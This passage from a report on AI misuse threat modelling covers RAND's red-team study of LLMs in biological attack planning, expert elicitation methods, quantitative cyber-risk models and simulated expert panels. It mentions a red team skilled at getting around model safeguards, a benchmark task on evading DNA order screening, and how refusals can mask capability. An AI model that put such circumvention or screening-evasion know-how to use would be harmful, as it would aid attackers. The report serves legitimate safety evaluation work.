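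RAND suggested that each of these twelve cells include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with language model experience. It then added three cells without this mix to one of the scenarios. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black" cell had a lot of experience with language models, including ways around their safeguards, but none in biology or operations. RAND added the black cell during the study because the other cells were struggling to get useful answers.

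Eight adjudicators, four biology experts and four security experts, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biology experts judged biological feasibility, and the security experts judged operational feasibility. All eight gave provisional scores, discussed their differences over two days, and then scored again.

Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biology and operations scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 8 for biology and 2 for operations gets √(8 × 2) = 4, rather than the ordinary average of 5. The geometric mean penalises lopsided plans because an attack needs both parts to work. A team with only one kind of knowledge therefore finds it harder to score well, which matters when comparing the unusual cells with the rest.

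Among the twelve mixed cells, those with a model averaged 3.30 and those with only the internet averaged 3.52. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64). No plan counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one point and would have needed ten times as many cells to detect one of 0.22. The study therefore could not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

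That verdict on the models is now out of date. Brent and McKelvey argued in a RAND publication at the end of 2025 that current models do increase the risk. The comparison between teams is less dated. The table gives the scores of all six cells that worked on the scenario with the unusual teams.

| Cell | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
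| Mixed, LLM A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Mixed, LLM B | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Operational experience, LLM A | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Operational experience, LLM B | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| AI experience, LLM B | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

(The row for the operational cell with LLM B must contain a misprint, since 3.00 and 1.25 would combine to 1.94. The cell comes last in either case.)

Three cells that worked on the same scenario with the same model, LLM B, scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition appeared to account for more of the variation than access to a model. Walsh (2024), reviewing the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also concluded that who is on the team probably matters more than whether the team has a model.

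This is plausible, but the study supports it less strongly than the spread of scores suggests. The effect of the model is an average over twelve cells, while the spread comes from three individual cells, and individual results vary more than averages. RAND had also deliberately made two of those three cells unusual. With LLM A, the operational cell scored only a quarter of a point below the mixed one.

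The black cell's score should also be adjusted downward. The cell started and finished later than the others, only four adjudicators judged its plan, and the plan did not go through the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point leaves about 4.7, which is still the best score in its scenario but lower than the 5.11 that one of the mixed cells scored in another scenario.

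The black cell succeeded even though its members hardly used the skill they were recruited for. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biological score mainly to diligent reading of published research, and report that the cell didn't rely on the model for the main tactics of its plan either. So what they call team composition may partly be effort. They also mention that members of the other cells differed in their deadlines and commitment, and in how much they already knew about the research.

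The operators' scores complicate the case for adding operators to evaluation teams. On operational feasibility, where their experience should have helped most, neither operational cell beat any of the mixed cells, and the black cell, with no operational background, came first. Two cells are far too few to show that operational experience is useless, and neither had anyone who could tell them whether the biology made sense. The previous section's argument was for putting operators and scientists together. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons available, and it doesn't support the idea that operators by themselves produce a better plan.

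The cells also interpreted their tasks differently. Some thought the attacker's objective was out of reach and planned for a lesser one. One spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. The mixed cell that scored 5.11 avoided some of the harder biology by outsourcing part of the work, so it could concentrate on the operation. A team that had mapped the attack assuming the attackers would do everything themselves would have missed that route.

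The study may also contain a case of mirror-imaging. A cell with LLM A complained that the model only saved time, since its members could "go into a paper" and get 90% of what they needed. That is a fair assessment of the model's value to researchers, but much weaker evidence of its value to someone who cannot read the paper. The two cells that knew little biology had no internet-only counterpart to show how they would have managed without a model.

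### When the same people write, run and judge

The people who write a threat model decide what counts as dangerous, those who run the test decide how hard to push the AI model, and those who mark the answers decide which would have helped an attacker. When the same people do all three, an error in the threat model reappears in the marking scheme, and the result seems to confirm the error. For example, if they believe that attackers need a particular technique, they will ask about that technique and give no credit to an answer that works without it.

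The newspaper study had a mild form of this problem. Two of its authors decided which threats applied and then marked the students' reports. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed. Because they had settled the right answers beforehand, their agreement shows that they applied the standard consistently, but not that the standard was complete.

RAND separated the roles better. Its project team wrote the scenarios, but only two of the eight adjudicators were RAND researchers. Two others came from Gryphon Scientific, two from biotechnology investment, one was a retired senior military officer, and one served in a campus police department. These outsiders could mark down an implausible plan, but by then it was too late to object to RAND's choice of the four attackers.

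OpenAI's early study of biological uplift, as Walsh describes it, shows why the marking matters. The company tested its own model, GPT-4, and concluded that it gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics objected to a statistical correction that set a stricter threshold for significance. Without it, the result would have been significant. Researchers often make such corrections when they run many comparisons, so OpenAI may well have been right. But OpenAI had a product at stake, and an outsider could have defended the same choice more easily.

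The scoring rules also had a large effect. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they were all correct. This makes sense if the attacker has to work alone and in order, but less sense for a group that could get the missing step from somebody else. The rule therefore rests on an assumption about the attacker that readers could easily overlook.

Automated marking can recreate the problem even when different people do the work. More than half of the tools in CSET's review used an AI model to judge answers, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring. CSET also found no discussion of how reliable these scores were in the tools' documentation. An AI judge may miss another AI's mistakes, and the risk is presumably greater when the two were trained on similar data.

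### The case for a single team

A developer still doesn't need to convene a large committee, because a small team can finish quickly, and a threat model that arrives after the release is too late to inform it. RAND's cells took seven weeks to write plans for attackers whom someone else had already described. With more teams, someone also has to combine what they produce. Carnegie Mellon's researchers used text-analysis software to collate the threats their participants identified, and still needed a human analyst to build one model from them.

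Secrecy is another reason to keep the team small. The complete task list for a biological attack is an information hazard, which is why the biothreat researchers restricted theirs, and every extra reader could leak it. A developer may also have to describe an unreleased model to anyone who helps.

A single author can keep the assumptions consistent. If one group assumes a lone attacker with a week and another assumes a gang with six months, a threat model that takes half its steps from each matches neither attacker. Mouton and colleagues had a similar problem when their cells interpreted the same scenario differently, which made the plans hard to compare. They suggested giving future cells more information and planning guidance in advance, but they also warned that too much standardisation leads to "brittle solutions" that work against a narrow set of threats. Both points are right, so a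 developer has to trade off consistency against covering a wider range of threats.

Responsibility is perhaps the best argument for having one team build the model. Somebody has to know why the threat model assumes $15,000 and not $50,000, and change the figure when it is wrong. With a committee, that can end up being nobody's job. The Dutch government's cyber security centre published interviews about software security (NCSC, 2025) in which many people stressed that developers should want to model threats, and preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes. Developers were also the most involved in the work. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements of what they missed, but an elaborate procedure that everyone resents is unlikely to work well.

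One good team can also find more threats than several average ones. The best team in the newspaper study found 53 threats and missed 2. On the independence assumption used earlier, it would take eight average teams to match that. However, this team had the smallest diagram to analyse, and it reported 15 incorrect threats, more than any other team. A developer also cannot tell in advance whether it has hired that team or the one that found 8 threats and missed 52. Both teams handed in lists of mostly correct threats.

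Speed, coherence and responsibility are reasons for one team to write the threat model and answer for it, but they don't require that team to supply all the ideas. Secrecy is a more serious objection to outside help, but it mainly limits how many outsiders a developer can consult.

### Team B

Adding a rival team is an obvious remedy, and American intelligence tried it in 1976. Critics of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that its annual estimates understated the Soviet threat. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, approved an experiment in which outside panels examined the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which studied Soviet strategic objectives.

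Team B accused CIA analysts of mirror-imaging, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear war as unwinnable and therefore something to deter. Team B argued that the Soviet leadership was preparing to fight and win such a war. This was a reasonable challenge, and historians still disagree about how much of it was right.

Team B's estimates of Soviet weapons, however, were too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that. It also considered whether the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound. Having found no evidence of a working system, it suggested that they might already have deployed one. No evidence can disprove an argument that treats finding nothing as support. The CIA later concluded that its own estimates from the period had mostly exaggerated how fast the Soviet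 Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B had made an existing overestimate worse.

The way the panel was chosen explains much of this. Its organisers picked people already known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. Although the members were independent of the agency, they shared this view, so the exercise replaced one set of shared assumptions with another. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it answered a complacent internal team with a panel of people who had already declared the model dangerous, or an alarmed team with people who had already declared it safe. It would do better to choose reviewers with knowledge the team lacks, such as experience of money laundering or of teaching beginners in a laboratory, without first asking what they expect to conclude.

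### Outside review and what the law requires

Outside reviewers, like domain experts, can help most before the tests exist, when they can still ask why the threat model has no insider or why every attacker in it works alone. Asking reviewers for their own list of attackers and steps before showing them the developer's would be better still, since people who read a tidy list first tend to comment on what it contains rather than what it omits.

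Carnegie Mellon's hybrid method brings together at least the system's users or buyers, its engineers and security experts. They keep even unlikely ideas while brainstorming, then discard those without a plausible attacker or attack route. For misuse evaluation, the equivalent group might be an AI developer, a domain expert and an operator. When Carnegie Mellon described the method, it was still running pilots and had not yet shown that the method finds more threats.

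Independent researchers can have less access to the models they need to test. Walsh points out that readers will suspect a conflict of interest when AI companies pay for their own studies, but that funding a university or non-profit doesn't guarantee its researchers access to unreleased or modified models. OpenAI could test a special version of GPT-4, while RAND had to accept its models' refusals. A reviewer who depends on the developer for access, money or the next contract also has a reason to soften criticism. The developer can reduce this problem by letting reviewers publish their disagreements, with dangerous details removed.

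Regulators have started to ask for outside involvement, mostly in testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code also requires signatories to develop risk scenarios, and it mentions expert interviews and panels as possible sources. It does not require outside approval of the scenarios before testing, so a company could write its threat model alone and then hire an independent evaluator to run tests based on it.

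California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is weaker on this point. Large developers must publish a framework describing their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, although the disclosure might embarrass it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, likewise relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

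## Combining judgements when experts disagree

Suppose a developer asks a malware researcher, a fraud investigator and an incident responder how often a criminal gang succeeds when it tries to break into a mid-sized company, and they answer 5%, 10% and 45%. The developer needs a single estimate, or at least a single range, before it can calculate anything from the threat model. The method it uses to arrive at one can matter as much as its choice of experts.

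Putting the three experts in a room until they agree tends to go badly. The first number anyone mentions becomes an anchor, and the others adjust too little from it. People defer to the most senior or confident person, and someone with an unusual estimate may drop it to avoid an argument. If the responder said 45% because she had seen a weakness that the other two hadn't, the group could miss the most useful information any of them had. The agreed figure also hides the disagreement from later readers.

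Banning discussion would make it harder to notice when experts disagree only because they understood the question differently. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how much an AI model would help criminals create malware. The study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, excluded two experts' answers after later conversations confirmed that both had misread the question. Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining numerical estimates, keeps the discussion but has experts give their estimates privately.

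### Delphi and IDEA

RAND developed the Delphi method, the best-known procedure for combining expert judgements, in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its usual form. Experts receive the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree, where they differ and the arguments for outlying estimates. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity prevents experts from deferring to a prominent colleague's estimate. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a 2015 review of the method's use, counts this reduced social pressure as a major strength.

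Numbers that settle aren't necessarily right, though. An expert who sees that everyone else said 10% may move towards 10% without having learned anything. The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi that does not aim for agreement. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out its four steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2017):

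1. Investigate: each expert studies the question, clarifies what it means and gives a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see how their estimates compare, and a facilitator helps them question one another's evidence and sort out different readings of the question.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final estimate.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

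For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The range comes first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and draw the range too tightly around it. Asking about the extremes first makes experts consider how the value could be very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as "between 0% and 100%". The fourth question lets experts choose their own confidence level and makes their ranges possible to check. If an expert claims 70% confidence on ten similar questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value.

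Suppose the developer asks the fraud investigator how many of 100 clerks would change a supplier's bank details after receiving a forged email. His lowest estimate is 5, his highest is 25 and his best guess is 10, and he is 60% confident that the true number lies in that range. Another expert gives a range with 80% confidence, so the analyst can't compare the two directly. One simple fix is to widen the investigator's range by multiplying the distance from his best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower distance grows from 5 to 6.7 and the upper from 15 to 20, which gives a range of about 3 to 30. This adjustment is crude, but without it an expert who claims less confidence in his range would look more precise than he is.

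Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background data until after the first round, because experts anchor on it even when it is irrelevant. AI researchers haven't always followed this advice. In the malware pilot, the experts knew from the start that earlier forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%. They needed a common baseline to estimate uplift, but the figure probably made their answers more alike.

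The evidence for the protocol is fairly good. Researchers tested it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, and found that adding one discussion stage to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. Some of those researchers also wrote the guide, so they had an interest in the result. A bigger limitation is that the tournament's questions eventually had answers, whereas nobody will ever observe the true chance that a criminal gang with a particular AI model breaks into a company. Evaluators therefore have to assume that a procedure that works for forecasting elections also works for estimating the chance of attacks.

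### Equal weights or past accuracy

The simplest way to combine estimates is to give every expert the same weight. For the three in the opening example, the average is 20%. An analyst who has reason to trust some experts more can use unequal weights. If the malware researcher gets a weight of 0.6, the investigator 0.3 and the responder 0.1, the combined estimate is 10.5%. If the researcher and the responder swap weights, the estimate rises to 30.5%.

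Reputation is a poor basis for these weights. Hemming and colleagues report that researchers in conservation could not tell in advance which experts would be reliable, but that past performance on similar questions did identify the most valuable ones. The best-known method of weighting by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. The analyst asks each expert test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. Experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges as often as it should and those ranges are narrow enough to be informative.

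Good test questions for misuse are hard to find. An analyst could ask security experts what share of last year's intrusions began with a stolen password, but those who know the answer may be no better at judging what a new AI model changes. In biology there are hardly any attacks to ask about. The laboratory trial that virologists misjudged badly would make a useful test question, because it concerns what novices can do with a model's help, but a handful of questions from one trial would all test the same piece of knowledge. Statisticians are still working on this problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for test questions whose answers depend on one another.

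The choice of weights doesn't always matter. Lorenz and Fritz report that in a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the equally weighted and performance-weighted medians for 2050 under strong warming were close. For AI misuse, equal weights are a reasonable default until someone builds a set of relevant test questions. Developers who use equal weights should publish the individual estimates, without names, so that readers who trust one kind of expert more can apply their own weights.

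Excluding an expert is also a form of weighting, with a weight of zero. Murray and colleagues had a good reason to exclude two people in the pilot. But an analyst who decides whom to exclude after seeing the numbers could easily remove the answers that look wrong, so it is safer to write the exclusion rule beforehand.

### Four factors multiplied together

A threat model usually needs several estimates, and the analyst has to combine those too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected yearly damage from misuse by multiplying four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The figures below are invented.

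| | Without the AI model | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | 1.2 times |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$1 million** | **$2.97 million** | **2.97 times** |

The damage almost triples, although no factor rises by more than half. An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would expect damage of $1.5 million and miss three quarters of the increase.

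Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose the model has no effect, but the experts overestimate each factor by 30%. Their estimate is then 1.3⁴ = 2.86 times the true $1 million, almost the same as the real increase in the table. If they are 20% too high on every factor, they get $2.07 million, and if they are 20% too low, $410,000. The larger figure is five times the smaller, although most experts would be happy to come within 20% of the truth on any of these quantities.

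Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the correct estimate is $1 million, multiplying two factors that are 20% too high by two that are 20% too low gives about $920,000. But an expert who thinks AI models are very capable will probably give high answers for all four factors, so the analyst can't rely on errors cancelling.

For the same reason, the analyst should keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert thinks a model will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, while another thinks it will change neither. The first expects four times the damage and the second no change, so their average is 2.5 times. If the analyst averages each factor first, the result is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times, which understates the average and hides their disagreement. Murray and colleagues avoid this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation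 many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges. Each time, it picks one expert, with equal chances for all, and draws every factor from that person's answers, so the spread of results includes the disagreement.

The formula leaves out some connections between the factors. For example, Murray and colleagues don't model how a higher success rate would presumably lead more people to attempt attacks. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare attacks do enormous damage, because experts give ranges only for the average attack.

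### The 2025 cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending deceptive emails to a leading state spying on another. The team graded the attackers on RAND's five levels. For each scenario, they first estimated the four factors assuming attackers get no real help from AI, using crime data, case studies and a review by one security expert.

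A reviewer who receives a finished set of numbers may accept them without checking them. The team tested this by sending one reviewer twelve probabilities with reasons, having falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but a single reviewer who catches planted errors may still miss subtler ones.

The team then linked the factors to what an AI model can do, using two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked the experts to suppose that this was the hardest one the AI model could solve, and to estimate how many actors there would be or how likely they would be to succeed. Anyone who knows a new model's benchmark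 score can use the answers to estimate the damage without reconvening the experts.

The malware pilot had used the same approach for a single step. Its experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the gang's chance of creating working malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts had worked in two groups with identical materials, and Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. That difference is larger than the effect the experts attributed to the early-2025 models, so another panel might have given quite a different answer.

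The full study was much more laborious. For the scenario in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in all. Each estimate included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and written reasons, and the experts did this twice, with a discussion between the rounds. That is up to 400 numbers per person for one of nine scenarios. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The team let experts work in their own time, but reports that one scenario can still take up to a month part-time. It approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part.

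For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional biographies, or "personas", and asked for estimates under each. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. Almost all of the findings below therefore come from an AI model's judgement of what AI models can do:

- In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage.
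- Models that could solve every benchmark task would increase it considerably further.
- None of the four factors was consistently the most important.
- There was no general pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

The first finding is weaker than it looks because the team had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to make a difference. The third finding is more useful to evaluators because most evaluators test only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed.

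In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used current AI models. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the shape of the experts' ranges. They calculate the average for quantities such as damage as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose the ransom without AI has a best guess of $1 million and a range of $0.5 million to $7.5 million, which gives an average of $2 million. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the average falls by 40% to $1.2 million, even though the expert expected ransoms to rise.

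The human experts on the small-company scenario had trouble too. One gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no fixed upper limit.

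Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help people compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Even the comparisons need care, because the problem with the ranges affects some scenarios more than others and could change how they rank. The warning matters because companies are under pressure to produce such figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but nobody has agreed what those are, so a precise dollar figure could easily be mistaken for state-of-the-art modelling.

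The best reason to publish the numbers anyway is that critics can then say exactly where they disagree. If a security expert reads that AI will triple the number of gangs carrying out ransom attacks, she can explain why the number is limited by the supply of people who launder the money. If she reads only that AI will "significantly" increase ransom attacks, she has no specific claim to dispute.

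### Panels of simulated experts

Simulated experts would solve the cost problem if they were as good as human ones. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the small-company ransom study with five simulated experts and an AI facilitator. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost about $11.

Since nobody knows the true values in a threat model, Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. In the first, they hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while always guessing the average score gave an error of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly worthless. This suggests the models had been using relevant knowledge about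 the systems and not just patterns in the numbers. The models did much worse when asked to recall the scores, so they probably hadn't memorised them.

These are good results on a fairly easy problem. The hidden score usually lay between scores the panel could see, and on one benchmark the largest error was for a hidden system that had outscored all the others. Threat modelling constantly requires estimates about AI models that are better than any yet seen. The test also used a single round of estimates, so it shows that the AI models can estimate benchmark scores but not that the Delphi procedure improves their answers.

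Simulated panels mostly came close to the human experts on probabilities but were sometimes far from them on quantities. The table shows the median final estimates in the ransom study for an AI model that can solve the hardest tasks. The last row is the product of the two medians, so it is only approximate.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
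| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

A developer that simulated its expert panel with Claude Opus 4.1 would expect almost 19 times as many attacks as one that used GPT-5.1. Both simulated panels gave the same obstacles, such as police action and a crowded criminal market, so a reader could not have predicted the gap from their written reasons. Murray and colleagues' own simulated experts tended to give lower estimates than the human experts, by up to 70% for some quantities. Because the estimates are multiplied together, if those for actors, attempts and damage were each half the human figure, the total would be an eighth of the human total.

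The personas add less variety than one would expect from their biographies. In the ransom study, different personas on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models hardly changed. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A developer would learn more from the disagreement between several AI models, and from the first-round answers, before feedback narrows the differences.

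One case shows how feedback can make a panel's estimates worse. The experts' worksheet gave the share of victims who pay a ransom as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. It then called for an estimate of the average ransom, without making clear whether to count victims who pay nothing. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each AI model started from 30% of that, or $165,000. The fifth persona on Claude Opus 4.1 first answered $575,000, in line with the humans, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after feedback showed it was an outlier. The fifth persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

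Delphi's anonymity is supposed to prevent this kind of conformity, but it didn't here. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the ambiguous question and ran the panels again, and every starting estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. Rerunning the panels was easy with models, whereas a human panel would have had to be reconvened. But the human experts can't have noticed the ambiguity either, or someone would have fixed the worksheet.

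The simulated experts were also poor at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating the ranges as confidence intervals, but a simulation like Murray and colleagues' needs ranges as well as best guesses. If the ranges are too narrow, the final estimate will look more certain than it is.

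Simulated panels most lack unpublished knowledge. One of Lorenz and Fritz's personas is a former intelligence analyst, but it has only a biography, with no case files. An AI model might guess that laundering limits how much a fraud gang can steal, since that is well known, but it would have to make up the figure that a fraud investigator would know from his cases. Simulated experts also can't go and check something, call a former colleague or be held responsible for advice that turns out to be wrong.

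Agreement with human experts is weak evidence that a simulated panel is accurate. The AI models learned from many of the same threat reports, news stories and textbooks that the humans read, so both can make the same mistakes. A simulated panel that perfectly reproduced the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts of when AI would match top virologists would also have been wrong by years. Agreement also depends on which humans are in the comparison. In the malware study, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one human group on average. Since the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the other.

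Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because at least one side must be wrong or have read the question differently. A developer could first run several AI models on a draft questionnaire, use their disagreements to find ambiguous wording, and then give human experts a shorter list of the questions whose answers change the total most. For the ransom scenario, that list would start with the number of actors and the number of attempts, and the developer would ask investigators who have counted them.

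## Turning the threat model into tests and thresholds

Even a good panel of experts can only estimate what a new AI model would do for an attacker, so the developer eventually has to test the model. Each choice in the test should follow from the threat model. The attacker profile determines whom to recruit, how much time they get and how much they can spend. The bottleneck determines the task. The tools attackers already have determine what the comparison group may use, and the harm determines the threshold, the result at which the developer will act.

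### One study's choices

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* makes these choices explicit. The paper, by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, reports on the two-day planning exercise described earlier. Results from previous studies were hard to compare because the studies defined non-experts, attacks and comparison groups differently.

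| Part of the threat model | Feature of the test | Choice in the Amazon study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker profile | Participants | For biology, at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field |
| Attack path and bottlenecks | Task | A written plan, from acquiring materials to carrying out the attack |
| Existing tools | Comparison group | Internet access through an ordinary search engine |
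| Harm | Pass mark | Scenarios with at least 100 casualties, and an improvement that is statistically significant and large enough to matter |

The limits on participants differed between domains. Participants in the nuclear group did not need to have taken any courses and could have taken at most two. "Non-expert" therefore meant a somewhat different attacker in each domain, and a difference between the biological and nuclear results could come from the participants as well as the model.

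The researchers also chose the weapon and the target, and gave each participant a persona with a life history and a motive. This made the plans easier to compare, but the study could not detect help with choosing a weapon or target. In the biothreat pilot, target selection had the largest share of risky answers of any category.

Two panels graded the plans. Technical experts scored each step for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated how likely security forces were to stop the plot at that step, and how likely the attacker was to manage the parts that needed no science. (The researchers call the first of these estimates "evasion likelihood" but define it as the chance of being caught, which a hurried grader could easily get backwards.)

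The study measured two kinds of uplift. For the first, the researchers compared plans that people wrote with the model to plans that others wrote with only a search engine. For the second, people wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on another day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, and people often improve a plan when they come back to it, so part of the second gain may come from the extra day. A group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra day.

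The conclusion depended on the threshold. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in every domain, which would have concerned a developer that used such instruction as its threshold. A developer that used uplift instead would have had cause for concern only about radiological weapons, the one domain where the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the search engine.

As in the hospital example, a result also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares the company's Beam model with 12 others whose weights anyone can download. On a task about getting past the screening of DNA orders, Beam averaged 27.9% and came eleventh of the 13. When Reflection took each model's best attempt out of three at each problem, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. The average fits a threat model in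 which the attacker gets one try, while the best-of-three score fits one in which the attacker can try three times and recognise the best result.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang links each attacker attribute to a choice about how to test the model. If the attacker only types into a chat window, testers can just reword their requests. If the attacker can alter the model's weights, testers should retrain the model before they test it. One attacker Zhang describes is a graduate researcher who already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests recruiting people with doctorates and testing whether the model helps them plan. Another is a small criminal group that knows little about its targets, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up the group's research on them.

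### What each kind of test leaves out

Benchmarks leave out the person who uses the model. Questions that experts write in technical language already contain much of what a novice would struggle to ask.

A benchmark's human scores need the same scrutiny. In *ABC-Bench*, every AI model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. The experts were biologists who could program and had a doctorate or similar experience. They had at most five hours for each task and received $200 for finishing it, and their average scores were between 20% and 33%. An attacker with six months could presumably do better without AI. The benchmark also covers only three steps of a longer path, as its designers acknowledge.

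A benchmark can also underestimate a model. One of the three tasks was to write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did better with a real robot than in the simulated test, and succeeded in all three experiments. In the laboratory, a person ran the model's code and sent back the error messages until it worked, which helped even though the person contributed no biology. In the simulation, the model had to check its own work and did not always do so.

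Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. Several models refused every version of the *ABC-Bench* task on DNA screening, so their results reflect their safeguards and show little about their ability. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability that an attacker could use by getting around the safeguards. According to Frontier Model Forum, evaluators therefore run many capability tests before the developer adds safeguards.

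Specialists who red-team a model for days can find dangerous help that no benchmark tests for, and one example is enough to prove that the help exists. But there is usually no matching group using a search engine instead, so the specialists can't say how much the model added. They also can't say how often an ordinary attacker would get the same help, since an ordinary attacker wouldn't ask the questions a specialist would.

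An uplift trial supplies the comparison, but evaluators only have the resources to run one on a few tasks with a few people. It also takes months, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results come out. Two trials published in February 2026, both using models from 2025, illustrate how much the choice of task matters.

### Two studies of novices

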